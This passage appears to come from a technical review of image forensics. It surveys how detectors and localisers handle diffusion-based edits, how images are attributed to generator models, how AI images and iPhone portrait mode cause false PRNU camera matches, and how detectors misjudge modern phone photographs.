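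The method of blending the region into its surroundings made little difference, with accuracies between 53 and 62 per cent for all seven methods. Ordinary damage to the picture did not explain the result either, since Hive still reached 88.5 per cent on inpainted pictures after further JPEG compression at quality 80.

The team also gave the detectors only part of each picture. The detector of Corvi and colleagues was 94.9 per cent accurate on inpainted pictures and 56.1 per cent on exchanged ones when given only the background. When given only the edited region, it was about 75 per cent accurate on both. A detector that uses features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, scored 87 per cent on the region alone but only 56 per cent on the whole exchanged picture. The region contains evidence that a test of the whole picture can miss. An examiner who suspects a particular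 object should test a crop of it, although testing many crops raises the chance of a false positive.

Retraining on exchanged pictures helped only modestly. The best of four networks trained on them reached 75.3 per cent accuracy on such pictures. Similar retraining raised the share of small edits that B-Free caught from 56 to 65 per cent, and its accuracy on exchanged pictures from FLUX.1, which was not in the training set, from 54.9 to 61.2 per cent. Retraining B-Free on ordinary inpainted pictures lowered its accuracy on exchanged pictures from 81.1 to 62.8 per cent, presumably because the decoded background gave it an easier cue to learn.

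### Common tools and human viewers

Several widely used editing tools already preserve the background. Nebioglu and colleagues tested Photoshop's Generative Fill, the "Only masked" setting of the Stable Diffusion interface Automatic1111, and a cropping option in the programming library Diffusers. Even though the team did not restore the original background itself, the detector of Corvi and colleagues was 57 to 58 per cent accurate on these tools' output, and B-Free was 82 to 83 per cent accurate. On the default output of Diffusers, which regenerates the whole picture, their accuracy was 95.1 and 97.7 per cent respectively. Someone can therefore evade most of these detectors unintentionally by using a common tool.

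To see whether people do better, the team showed 153 participants 20 pictures each, one at a time, and asked whether each was real or edited. They correctly identified 71.6 per cent of the authentic photographs, 63.8 per cent of the inpainted pictures and 56.2 per cent of the exchanged ones. The 7.6-point difference between the two kinds of edit was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

Participants called 56.2 per cent of the exchanged pictures edited, which the paper treats as close to guessing. But they called only 28.4 per cent of the authentic photographs edited, so they were about twice as likely to say "edited" when a picture had been exchanged. Averaged over authentic and edited pictures, their accuracy was 67.7 per cent with inpainted pictures and 63.9 per cent with exchanged ones. The commercial services scored about 55 per cent on exchanged pictures.

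Faces account for much of the drop. In pictures of faces edited outside the face, participants detected 70.6 per cent of the inpainted versions and 55.1 per cent of the exchanged ones. In indoor scenes, the figures were 57.9 and 57.3 per cent. Participants seem to have noticed the decoder's small distortions of the face, which the exchange removes. A viewer who thinks a portrait "looks edited" may be responding to the same decoder trace that the software detects, and may be wrong about where the edit is.

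### Edits with an original background

Restoring the original background removes the network's traces there and brings back the camera's PRNU pattern and the JPEG history. The generated region has neither of these. A PRNU test on the whole picture would therefore match the camera, which is correct for most of the pixels but misleading about the edit. The region has to be tested separately, and this is hard when it is small. A region with 4 per cent of the pixels gives a correlation with about five times as much random variation as the whole picture (1/√0.04 = 5), if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel.

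Localisers are networks that mark the pixels they classify as altered. Researchers score the marked region by its overlap with the true mask, which is the set of pixels that were actually altered. If the region and the mask each contain 100 pixels and share 50, they cover 150 pixels in total, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 50/150, or 0.33. The F1 score is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sizes, which gives 100/200, or 0.5. Both scores are 1 for a perfect match.

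Mareen and colleagues tested eight localisers on spliced and fully regenerated edits of COCO photographs. CAT-Net, which relies on traces of JPEG compression, averaged an F1 of 0.89 on spliced pictures and 0.02 on regenerated ones. TruFor, which combines the visible picture with a learned pattern of camera noise, fell from 0.75 to 0.14. B-Free, a whole-image detector, averaged an AUC of 0.90 on regenerated pictures, but the team left spliced pictures out of that test because whole-image detectors consistently fail on them.

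An examiner therefore needs both kinds of tool, since one can give a good result when the other gives a useless one. Even on spliced pictures, though, results may depend on the file's history. Doi and colleagues tested CAT-Net on spliced pictures from the first version of the same dataset and measured an F1 of 0.23, while TruFor scored 0.80, close to its earlier result. The two teams may have prepared the files differently, which would matter most for CAT-Net because it needs intact JPEG traces.

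### Generated content and merely decoded content

In a fully regenerated picture, both the edit and its surroundings have passed through the decoder, so to locate the edit, a method has to distinguish what the denoiser created from what the decoder only rebuilt.

*DiffusionPrint* describes a network trained to ignore the traces a decoder leaves. Training treats a patch of a photograph and its decoded copies as matches, and does the same for a generated patch and a version of it newly inpainted by the same model. The network learns to give matching patches similar features and to separate generated patches from the authentic ones that resemble them most. A simple classifier then distinguished generated from authentic patches with 88.2 per cent accuracy, in a test that included 22 generators not seen in training. However, half of the authentic patches had never been through a decoder, so this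 figure only partly reflects the harder task of telling generated patches from decoded authentic ones.

How much these features help locate an edit depends on the generator. When they replaced the camera-noise pattern in TruFor, and both the original and modified detectors were retrained on regenerated pictures, the F1 for randomly placed edits rose from 0.46 to 0.74 on one version of FLUX.1. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.25.

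DinoLizer, a three-class localiser by Doi and colleagues, has a separate class for pixels that were only decoded. It applies the vision network DINOv2 to overlapping windows of 504×504 pixels, classifies each patch of 14×14 pixels and adds up the results where windows overlap. The team trained it on the B-Free pictures and 118,000 edits from the TGIF collection. The table gives the average IoU on nine test sets, with TruFor for comparison.

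| Test set | Background | DinoLizer | TruFor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the Brush | Original | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| CocoGlide | Original | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| TGIF | Original | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| SAGI, spliced | Original | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| FOSSIL, spliced | Original | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| SAGI, regenerated | Decoded | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| SIDA | Decoded | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| MagicBrush | Decoded | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| FOSSIL, regenerated | Decoded | 0.45 | 0.11 |

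DinoLizer's average score drops from 0.59 on original backgrounds to 0.50 on decoded ones, while TruFor's drops from 0.46 to 0.18. The two FOSSIL rows are the most useful comparison because the team made both kinds of picture with the same procedure, using editors such as Flux Kontext and Qwen. On CocoGlide, DinoLizer's F1 stayed nearly constant under JPEG compression down to quality 40 but fell markedly when the team added random noise.

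Removing the separate class for decoded pixels lowered the average IoU from 0.55 to 0.51. The tests somewhat favour DinoLizer because its training data included TGIF edits and its authentic training photographs came from COCO, as did those in most of the test sets. An IoU of 0.45 on regenerated pictures is high enough to direct an examiner to an area but too low to show exactly which pixels changed.

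### Low energy inside an edit

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Order within Chaos*, look for edits in the differences between neighbouring pixels, which they call local energy. They argue that sensor noise keeps this energy high in a photograph, while a diffusion model produces smoother pixels. At the boundary of the edit, where two kinds of content meet, they expect a spike. Their method, FLAME, computes for each pixel p

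L(p) = average of tanh(‖I(p) − I(q)‖² / τ²)

over its eight neighbours q, where I is the colour on a scale from 0 to 1. The function tanh levels off at 1, so strong edges in the scene cannot dominate the map.

The team's best value of τ was 0.004, about one level on the 8-bit scale. With this τ, a one-level difference between neighbouring pixels gives a map value of 0.75 if it occurs in a single colour channel and 0.99 if it occurs in all three. The map therefore shows little more than whether neighbouring pixels differ at all. In textured areas they nearly always do, whether a camera or a network produced them, so the map should be most informative in smooth areas. But smooth areas of authentic photographs can also have low energy, and the paper lists them as a source of false positives.

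The paper also presents the energy difference as a theorem, but the proof assumes that authentic regions have more energy than generated ones. The paper justifies this assumption with sensor noise, but its own model of editing sends the whole picture through the decoder, which removes most of that noise from the background too. The argument therefore fits edits spliced into the original photograph better than edits that regenerate the whole picture.

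In FLAME, a small network turns the map into a rough mask, and Segment Anything, a network that outlines objects, then refines the mask. Replacing the map with the ordinary colour picture lowered the IoU on validation pictures from 0.567 to 0.294, so the map does help.

FLAME, trained on MagicBrush and a part of SIDA, reached an IoU of 0.469 on CocoGlide and 0.501 on AutoSplice, a set of DALL·E 2 edits. Its IoU was much lower on newer editors, at 0.321 for Qwen-Image-Edit, 0.285 for Flux Kontext and 0.216 for Nano Banana. Retraining with 500 Qwen edits raised these values to 0.482, 0.446 and 0.391. The gains on Flux Kontext and Nano Banana, which were not in the new training data, suggest that recent models share some traces.

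JPEG compression makes FLAME much less accurate. At JPEG quality 75, its IoU on MagicBrush fell from 0.538 to 0.267. Across the seven test sets, its accuracy in deciding whether a picture contained any edit fell from about 79 to 54 per cent, close to guessing.

### Objects and plausible edits

A mask can follow an object's outline convincingly and still be wrong. Mareen and colleagues retrained TruFor on regenerated pictures in which every edit replaced an object. In a test picture, TruFor correctly marked an inpainted tennis racket. When the team instead inpainted a random rectangle in the background, TruFor marked the untouched racket. Adding randomly placed edits to the training data reduced this bias toward objects.

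Boundaries are also unreliable because, as *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) points out, diffusion editors can blend new content into its surroundings, and a change of lighting or texture may not have a clear edge.

Localisers may also respond to whether the content makes sense. In *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used each of four recent editors to replace the same object in a photograph twice, once with something plausible and once with something absurd, such as a cat with an extra head. They tested nine localisers on photographs from three collections, and the average IoU was lower for the plausible edits in 26 of the 27 combinations of localiser and collection.

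Localisers scored poorly on both plausible and absurd edits. On COCO photographs, the best one averaged 0.186 for plausible edits and 0.221 for absurd ones, while TruFor averaged 0.070 and 0.094. Another network estimated the reference masks, so errors in those masks may partly explain the low scores. Still, a localiser that marks an odd-looking object may add little to what a viewer has already noticed, and it is less reliable on believable edits, which matter most in a dispute.

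### Matching the evidence to the claim

An examiner needs a decoder trace across the picture to support the claim that a file passed through a generative editor. A high score from a whole-image detector or spectral peaks in the background can provide this. Loss of the PRNU pattern everywhere is also consistent with the claim, but it is weaker evidence because other processing can remove the pattern too. A clear decoder trace does not establish an edit, since a laundered photograph has one as well. If the trace is absent, the examiner still cannot rule out a generative edit, because the tool may have restored the background.

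To claim that a network generated a particular region, an examiner needs evidence from that region. In a spliced picture, missing sensor noise or a broken JPEG grid can show that someone replaced the pixels, but a piece pasted from another photograph can leave the same signs. The examiner therefore also needs a trace of generation inside the region, for example from a detector applied to the crop. In a regenerated picture, the surroundings also carry the decoder's trace, so the examiner has to distinguish the region from them, as DinoLizer and *DiffusionPrint* attempt to do.

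Correctly locating an edit shows only that a network produced the pixels in that region. A diffusion model can redraw an object that was really there, so deciding whether an object was invented may require the original file or another photograph of the scene. Comparing the edited picture with the original would also show whether the editor pasted a new region into the original or regenerated the whole picture. If it pasted in a region, the two files differ only there, apart from any later compression. In the regenerated pictures of Nebioglu and colleagues, 43 per cent of the total pixel difference lay outside the edited region.

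## Identifying the model that made an image

An analyst attributes an image to a model by comparing it with images whose source is known. Marra and colleagues correlate the image's noise residual with the average residual of many images from one generator.

### Averaging and correlation

Suppose a generator adds the same pattern F, of +0.5 or −0.5 grey levels per pixel, to every image. The rest of each residual, mostly leftover edges and texture, differs from image to image. Treat it as random noise W with a standard deviation σ of 5 levels. The average of N residuals is then

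F̂ = F + (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_N) / N.

If the noise terms are independent, the variance of their sum is Nσ², and the variance of their average is σ²/N. With σ = 5, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 5/√N, which is 3.5 levels for two images and 0.22 for 512. The pattern stays at 0.5, so it is a seventh as strong as the noise with two images and more than twice as strong with 512.

The questioned image provides only one residual, in which the pattern is a tenth as strong as the noise. Correlation can still find the pattern because every pixel contributes a little evidence. The analyst subtracts the mean from both the residual and the average, scales both to unit length, multiplies them pixel by pixel and adds the products. In this example, the expected result for a matching image is about 0.09. An unrelated image of 256×256 pixels would give a value near zero, with a standard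 deviation of 1/√65,536, or about 0.004. The margin is smaller in practice because neighbouring pixels in a real residual are not independent.

Averaging also preserves anything else the images share, such as the outline of a centred face, or a compression grid copied from the training pictures, as in the bedroom images that Corvi and colleagues examined. A stable average therefore characterises a set of images, and the network's layers may be only part of the cause.

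With two GANs, the correlation separated matching from non-matching images with AUCs of 0.990 and 0.998. Marra and colleagues then tested 22 sources: nine versions of CycleGAN, six of ProGAN, five of StarGAN and two Nikon cameras. They averaged 512 residuals per source and assigned each of the remaining 488 images from each source to the closest average. This was correct for 90.3 per cent of the images, compared with 4.5 per cent by guessing. The method mainly confused two of the StarGAN sources, "male" and "smiling". These errors hardly count against the method, because all five StarGAN sources are one network with the same weights, set to make different changes to a face.

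### Other ways to measure a fingerprint

Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, replaced the average with a convolutional classifier trained on 100,000 images from each source. It distinguished images from four GANs and real photographs with 99.4 per cent accuracy on faces and 98.6 per cent on bedrooms. The averaging method reached 86.6 and 67.8 per cent in the same test.

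A classifier may use any difference between its training sets, including what the images show. *Learning to Disentangle GAN Fingerprint for Fake Image Attribution* (2021) warns that such a classifier may do poorly on images with other content. Yu and colleagues reduced this risk by training all four GANs on the same photographs. In a related test, the classifier stayed accurate on the tenth of the images that most resembled real photographs, so it did not depend on obvious flaws.

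*DeepFake Detection by Analyzing Convolutional Traces* (Guarnera, Giudice and Battiato, 2020) estimates how each pixel depends on its neighbours. In the row 10, 12, 14, 13, 12, for example, the second and fourth values are the averages of the values beside them, as if an upsampling step had filled them in. An analyst who knew either which pixels followed such a rule or the rule's weights (here ½ and ½) could easily work out the other.

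Expectation maximisation solves both problems by alternating between them. It starts with random weights k and uses each pixel's prediction error to calculate the probability w that the pixel follows the rule. It then chooses new weights that minimise

Σ w(x, y) · [I(x, y) − Σ k(s, t) · I(x + s, y + t)]²,

where I is the image and the inner sum runs over the neighbours. Pixels that fit the rule badly count for little. After repeating both steps many times with a 3×3 neighbourhood, the method has eight weights for each colour channel, 24 in total, which it passes to a simple classifier.

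In separate tests, these weights distinguished photographs of celebrities from the output of each of five GANs with accuracies from 88.4 to 99.8 per cent, and StyleGAN from StyleGAN2 with 99.3 per cent accuracy. Each test had only two possible answers. Guarnera and colleagues suggest that the weights reflect the generator's last convolutional layer, but their results support this only weakly. The neighbourhood size that best separated a GAN's output from photographs matched that layer's kernel size for only one of the five GANs. Demosaicing also makes pixels depend on their neighbours, so photographs have such weights too.

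Song, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2024), in *ManiFPT*, object that such methods measure fingerprints without defining them. Their own definition starts from the manifold of real data, the thin region that real images occupy among all possible arrangements of pixels. If x is a generated image and x* is the closest point on the manifold, the artefact in x is

a(x) = x − x*,

and the generator's fingerprint is the set of artefacts in all the images it can produce. A generator whose images all lay on the manifold would have no fingerprint, since every difference would be zero.

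In practice nobody knows the manifold, so Song and colleagues use the most similar image in the generator's training set as x*. The comparison can use pixels, frequencies or the features of a pretrained network. A classifier then learns to recognise each generator from the differences. The method requires the training images, which companies rarely publish. The definition is also very broad, because both a sixth finger and a spectral peak count as artefacts. It does not guarantee that two generators have different fingerprints, so an examiner would have to show that separately.

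Song and colleagues also grouped generators by their fingerprints and measured how closely the groups matched the generators' design choices, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The type of upsampling scored 0.64 on average, the training objective 0.61 and the activation function 0.43. This fits earlier evidence that upsampling leaves a more usable trace than activation functions.

Retrieval avoids training a new classifier whenever a new generator appears. *Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes LIDA, which keeps a register with a few images from each generator and attributes a new image to the generator of the most similar one. It first discards most of the scene by using only the three lowest bits of each colour value. If all three are zero, as in 120, the value becomes 0; otherwise, as in 121, it becomes 255. An examiner can add a generator by registering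 a few of its images and can show a court the image that matched.

### Accuracy and the number of candidates

Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, returned to a plain classifier but trained it on 64×64-pixel patches. The network has only three convolutional layers. It scores every patch of an image and averages the scores. The table compares it with the other methods.

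| Method | Candidates | Accuracy (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged residuals | 20 GAN sources, 2 cameras | 90.3 | 4.5 |
| Classifier on whole images, faces | 4 GANs, photographs | 99.4 | 20.0 |
| Neighbour weights | StyleGAN, StyleGAN2 | 99.3 | 50.0 |
| Distance from real data, FFHQ faces | 8 generators, photographs | 66.1 | 11.1 |
| Distance from real data, CelebA-HQ faces | 17 generators, photographs | 64.8 | 5.6 |
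| Retrieval, GenImage | 8 generators, photographs | 54.0 | 11.1 |
| Retrieval, WildFake | 10 groups of generators, photographs | 62.3 | 9.1 |
| Classifier on patches, DRAGON | 25 generators | 98.9 | 4.0 |
| Classifier on patches, OpenFake | 27 generators | 95.0 | 3.7 |

The rows cannot be used to rank the methods, because each used different images. The retrieval figures are for ten registered images per generator, while the patch classifier trained on 750. But LIDA identified only 24.0 per cent of the DRAGON images and 17.7 per cent of the OpenFake images when Livne and colleagues registered their whole training set. The classifier of Yu and colleagues also did much worse when another team used it, scoring 60.5 per cent on the FFHQ set of Song and colleagues. The number of candidates evidently matters less than the choice of images and how the method processes them.

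Small patches help because the trace is fine texture that occurs throughout the image. In a test with 20 generators and only 75 training images from each, a classifier given the whole 1024×1024 image was 51.7 per cent accurate. With 64×64 patches, accuracy was 86.9 per cent from a single patch and 98.6 per cent from all the patches together.

Livne and colleagues confirmed this by adding the high-frequency texture of a generated image to the coarse content of a real photograph. The stronger they made the texture, the more often the classifier attributed the image to the generator the texture came from. This also worked, though less well, after they cut the texture into 8×8 blocks and shuffled them. Adding texture could give even a flat grey picture a fingerprint. The classifier therefore does not need the scene to identify the generator. Someone could also use this method to forge a fingerprint.

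About ten of the 25 DRAGON generators use the same SDXL autoencoder, yet the classifier distinguished nearly all of them. Their shared decoder cannot explain this, so the images must also contain traces of earlier steps, although most of what detectors use comes from the decoder. Some of the differences may come from the generators' settings. Each generator ran with only one configuration, and Livne and colleagues did not test whether changing a setting, such as the number of denoising steps, would change the fingerprint. This matters because a suspect may well have used different settings from those used to make the examiner's reference images.

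### When the true source is not on the list

A classifier trained on K models assigns every image to one of the K, possibly with high confidence, even if another model made it. Suppose three models receive raw scores of 2, −1 and −1. Softmax, the usual way to convert scores to probabilities, raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives 91, 4.5 and 4.5 per cent. This calculation assumes that one of the three models made the image, so the 91 per cent does not account for the possibility of a fourth.

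The usual remedy is to add an "unknown" answer. Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini (2026), in *Face-trace*, reject an image when a score s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Their score is the energy, commonly defined as

s(x) = −log Σ exp(zᵢ),

where zᵢ is the raw score of model i. Energy depends on the overall size of the raw scores, which softmax ignores. Scores of 12, 9 and 9 also give 91 per cent for the first model, but their energy is −12.1, compared with −2.1 for 2, −1 and −1. With a threshold of −5, the system would accept the first image and reject the second.

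On generated faces, this method identified the correct source for 96.7 per cent of the images from known generators. Its balanced accuracy in separating known from unknown generators was only 71.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A system with about this balanced accuracy might accept 80 per cent of the images from known generators and reject 62.5 per cent of those from unknown ones. It would wrongly attribute the other 37.5 per cent of the unknown generators' images to known generators.

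Livne and colleagues trained their patch classifier on 17 of the OpenFake generators and treated the other ten as unknown, repeating the test with five random divisions of the generators. They plotted the share of known images correctly attributed against the share of unknown images wrongly accepted. The area under this curve averaged 0.875, where 1 would be perfect. The classifier's 95.8 per cent accuracy on the known generators meant that the area could not have been much higher than 0.958.

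These figures measure rejection, which is easier than naming a model the system has never seen. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025), another attribution method for faces, makes the same distinction. According to *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), most earlier work on unknown sources covers only GANs or identifies an architecture instead of a specific model. Retrieval always finds some registered image that is the most similar, so it needs a minimum similarity below which the examiner reports no match.

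An examiner could group rejected images by similarity to link several of them to one unidentified source. When Infantino and colleagues grouped theirs, 87.7 per cent of the images came from the most common generator in their group. Livne and colleagues found seven groups for their ten unknown generators, because images from models of the same family ended up together.

### Retrained and fine-tuned versions

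Two copies of one model can have different fingerprints even if they share an architecture and training data. Yu and colleagues trained ProGAN ten times on the same photographs, changing only the seed that sets the random starting weights. Their classifier distinguished the ten copies from one another and from real photographs with 99.1 per cent accuracy on faces and 97.0 per cent on bedrooms. Changing one of the 100,000 training photographs also produced a distinguishable copy. When both the seed and the data were the same, the classifier did no better than chance. GAN training has no single end point, so a small early difference leads to different final weights.

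The fingerprint in these experiments is therefore specific to one set of weights. Everyone who downloads those weights produces images with the same fingerprint, so a match does not identify a user. If a company retrains a model without announcing it, the examiner's reference images may no longer match.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues, however, cite work showing that images from retrained and fine-tuned GANs keep traces of their architecture. Marra and colleagues had also seen weak correlations between separately trained networks of the same design. An image can thus carry separate traces of the model's architecture and its exact weights.

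Fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model a little further, are very common and difficult for open-set tests. In the tests of Livne and colleagues, the classifier was worst at rejecting fine-tuned versions of a known model, which it confidently assigned to a closely related model. Training on examples of the missing models helps. Retraining only the last layer on all 27 generators gave 85.1 per cent accuracy on the ten new ones, while accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8 to 93.3 per cent.

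An examiner without reference images for every plausible variant should name only the family, and even that requires care. When Livne and colleagues grouped the OpenFake generators by their average features, seven of the eight in the Flux family ended up in the same group, including HiDream, which reuses Flux's autoencoder, but Flux 1.1 Pro did not.

### False matches with smartphones

The averaging method came from camera identification, so generated images might also match a real camera's fingerprint. Klier and Baier (2026) tested this in *Boon or Bane* by comparing images from ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4 with the PRNU patterns of 22 smartphones. They used the standard PRNU score and its usual threshold of 60.

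Every ChatGPT image falsely matched every phone, and the false-positive rate for Firefly images was 61 per cent. An examiner who followed the standard procedure could therefore conclude that a suspect's phone had taken an incriminating picture that was actually AI-generated.

An anomaly of unknown origin in the last corner pixels of the generated images caused the false matches. In one Firefly example, the correlation there was about ten million times as large as in the surrounding area. When Klier and Baier cropped the images and the phone patterns to the central 512×512 pixels, all the false matches disappeared. The study is small, with 51 ChatGPT and 99 Firefly test images, and the phones date from 2021 or earlier. But cropping the image to see whether the match remains is a simple check that any PRNU examination should include.

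Klier and Baier also built fingerprints for the two generators from only three images per model and size. Images of the same size matched very strongly, with median scores of about 549,000 for ChatGPT and 61,000 for Firefly. After cropping, the medians were still about 85,000 and 3,400. Images from the same generator in another size scored about 22 after cropping, no higher than phone photographs. A reference collection therefore needs images in every size the generator offers.

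Klier and Baier also question the formula behind the averaging method. Marra and colleagues assume that a generator's fingerprint is additive, meaning equally strong in bright and dark areas, whereas PRNU gets stronger as light increases. Klier and Baier found an average correlation between noise and brightness of about −0.5 in both generated images and phone photographs. They conclude that the noise in generated images is not mainly additive.

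The test does not clearly show a pattern that grows with the light. Such a pattern should be stronger in bright areas, but the negative correlation means that dark areas were noisier. The test also covers the whole residual, and the shared fingerprint is only a small part of it. The relation between noise and brightness was still similar in both kinds of image, so an examiner cannot use it to tell them apart.

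### Traces of the machine that ran the model

The computer that runs a network can also affect its output. Computers round numbers at each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because rounding removes the 1, but it gives 1 if the subtraction comes first. Different processors and software libraries do the steps in different orders to save time.

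*Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) describes a test of this effect with three image classifiers on nine computers, some rented in the cloud. The same model and input gave at least four different sets of outputs, depending largely on the processor generation. In a further test on three of the computers, the differences came from how the software planned the calculation. When all three used a plan made on one of them, their results were identical.

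The study leaves image generators to future work. The differences it found are tiny, about one millionth in the published examples, and rounding to the 256 levels per colour of a stored image would hide most of them. If a decoder's outputs differed by one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1, about 200 of the 786,432 values in a 512×512 colour image would round to a different level. To find those values, an examiner would need the original uncompressed file, the exact model and every input to it, including the prompt, the settings and the random starting noise. With all of these, the examiner could run the model on several computers and rule out those that did not reproduce the file.

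## How cameras, compression and resizing add and remove traces

Real photographs can also carry traces of neural networks, because most phones use networks to produce pictures and a new file format uses networks to compress them. Ordinary saving, resizing and sharing can remove traces from a generated image.

### How phones compute a photograph

A phone's small lens and sensor collect little light, so a single exposure contains a lot of noise. To compensate, the phone takes a burst of frames, then aligns and merges them in software. Averaging nine frames, for example, reduces independent noise to a third (1/√9). Apple markets a version of this as Deep Fusion. Other networks brighten dark scenes or sharpen edges, and phones with several cameras combine their pictures when the user zooms.

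Merging a burst of frames removes sensor noise, whose absence can count as a sign of generation. If the camera moves during the burst, merging should also weaken the PRNU pattern, another sign of an authentic photograph, because aligning the scene shifts each frame's pattern to a different position. The networks that denoise, sharpen and enlarge photographs contain many of the same parts as a generator, so they may also add traces.

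Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, argue that this undermines the usual division of images into "real" and "fake". More than 90 per cent of photographs now come from phones, but researchers test their detectors on much older pictures. Eight of the 15 detection datasets that Keuper and Keuper surveyed took authentic images from ImageNet, a collection from 2009. Even in Re-LAION-5B, a web collection reissued in 2024, the photographs were on average seven to eight years old.

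One study tested six detectors on 1,000 iPhone photographs from Re-LAION-5B and a few dozen raw files that the researchers took with an iPhone 13 mini and an iPhone 15 Pro. The detector of Frank and colleagues correctly classified as authentic 75 per cent of the real images in a standard benchmark, 88 per cent of the web photographs and 50 per cent of the new ones. For a detector called LGrad, the figures were 74, 74 and 27 per cent. A third detector, Fusing, accepted every photograph from the 13 mini and none from the 15 Pro. Two of the six performed well on the new photographs, but DIRE wrongly flagged every iPhone picture in both sets.

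The test is too small to settle the question. The web photographs were also compressed and mostly shrunk, while the new ones were raw files, so the missing compression, rather than the phone's processing, could explain the drop. Another comparison used the same scenes in good and poor light, on the assumption that phones process dark scenes more heavily. The share of photographs that Frank and colleagues' detector passed as real fell from 100 per cent in good light to 50 per cent in poor light. The other five detectors did no worse in poor light, and two of them did better.

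Keuper and Keuper conclude that asking whether an algorithm altered an image no longer makes sense, because the answer is nearly always yes. They would instead ask whether someone altered it with harmful intent. They admit that intent is hard to infer from an image, and they offer no rule for which alterations are acceptable. They also suggest that detectors may be the wrong tool, and point to watermarks and signatures as alternatives.

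### Detail that the camera invents

Some processing changes what a picture appears to show. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* explains that this risk depends on how the developer trained each network. Early stages of camera processing, such as denoising, usually learn to reproduce a known target as exactly as possible. Later stages, such as digital zoom and low-light enhancement, often learn from perceptual or adversarial losses, which reward plausible detail, whether or not it was in the scene.

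In the paper's examples, enlarging a face turned brown eyes green, and enlarging a licence plate turned "GQB" into "608". In a photograph of distant text, "mail" became "mall", and a second photograph taken from closer up confirmed the original word. Brightening a dark picture made a QR code unreadable. The paper mostly used public datasets and published networks as stand-ins for a phone's software, and its authors hand-picked the text examples. The results therefore show that such errors can happen, but they don't measure how often phones make them.

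Such a photograph could be hard to distinguish from a generated image. Li, Yang and colleagues trained a detector on photographs that a GAN had enlarged, labelling them fake. A detector trained this way might well flag a phone picture enlarged by a similar network.

As a remedy, the paper proposes that the camera store a 180-kilobyte neural network in each file, which can turn the enhanced picture back into an approximation of the earlier one. On enlarged natural images, the recovered versions scored an average of 32.96 decibels, equivalent to a typical error of about 6 grey levels out of 255. An examiner could compare the two versions, but only if the manufacturer had built this feature into the camera and the file still had its metadata.

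### Synthetic noise in portrait mode

Apple's portrait mode blurs the background in software. The blur also removes the noise there, which would make the background look unnaturally smooth beside the sharp subject, so the phone adds synthetic noise. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez (2025), in *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, model a blurred area as

Z = Y′ + γ · G(Y′) · P + Φ

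where Y′ is the blurred picture, P is a fixed pattern, G adjusts the pattern to the local brightness, γ adjusts it to the camera's light sensitivity setting, and Φ is the remaining noise.

Every phone of the same model and software version adds the same P, and many models share all or part of it. A PRNU test can misidentify this shared pattern as the pattern of one sensor. In data from three iPhone 11 Pro owners, portraits taken by one owner falsely matched the others' phones. Raising the usual threshold of 60 cannot solve the problem alone, because false matches can score thousands of times higher.

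The remedy is to find the areas that contain P and exclude them from the comparison. Doing this and raising the threshold to 160 left only one error, a missed match. The pattern is also a trace of portrait mode. The method of Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found it in 401 of 402 Apple portraits and in none of 9,677 other photographs.

### Twelve detectors on phone photographs

von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, tested the argument about phones on a much larger scale. (Janis Keuper is an author of both papers.) They searched Re-LAION-5B for pictures larger than 1024×1024 pixels whose metadata named one of 36 phone makers, then removed about 100,000 drawings, screenshots, maps and other non-photographs. This left 935,399 photographs. From these they drew a random sample of 10,000, balanced by manufacturer, and were able to download and score 9,115. DIRE, which is slow, scored only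 738.

They call a picture real if a camera captured the scene, however much the phone processed the image, and fake only if a generative model produced the content. By this definition, a detector is wrong whenever it flags a phone photograph as fake.

The twelve detectors cover the main approaches. CNNDetection, NPR and Tiny-LaDeDa look for traces of upsampling. UnivFD, CLIP-RB, IAPL and Effort use features from CLIP. DIRE and AEROBLADE reconstruct the image, and AIDE combines selected frequencies with a general classifier. The two versions of RIGID add slight noise to an image and measure how much its features change.

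Von Stryk and Keuper used 10,000 pictures from the NTIRE 2026 challenge, a competition on detecting AI-generated images in the wild, to test detectors on recent generated content. The table gives each detector's AUC on these pictures and the percentage of phone photographs it flagged at two thresholds.

| Detector | AUC, NTIRE 2026 | Flagged, threshold set on old GAN images (%) | Flagged, threshold set on NTIRE 2026 (%) |
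|---|---|---|---|
| RIGID with DINOv3 | 0.624 | 97.7 | 63.3 |
| UnivFD | 0.600 | 0.2 | 39.1 |
| RIGID | 0.596 | 97.9 | 58.2 |
| AEROBLADE | 0.587 | 94.6 | 51.5 |
| CLIP-RB | 0.517 | 6.1 | 42.9 |
| IAPL | 0.505 | 2.1 | 89.3 |
| DIRE | 0.500 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| CNNDetection | 0.471 | 10.5 | 17.4 |
| Effort | 0.457 | 3.6 | 91.3 |
| Tiny-LaDeDa | 0.431 | 38.4 | 62.8 |
| NPR | 0.420 | 46.6 | 60.2 |
| AIDE | 0.417 | 44.6 | 83.1 |

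These detectors' developers had reported AUCs between 0.85 and 1.00 on their own test data. On the NTIRE pictures, only five of the twelve detectors did better than chance, and another five did worse, tending to give authentic pictures higher scores than fakes. When the threshold allowed 5 per cent false positives on NTIRE's authentic pictures, no detector caught more than 13.5 per cent of the fakes.

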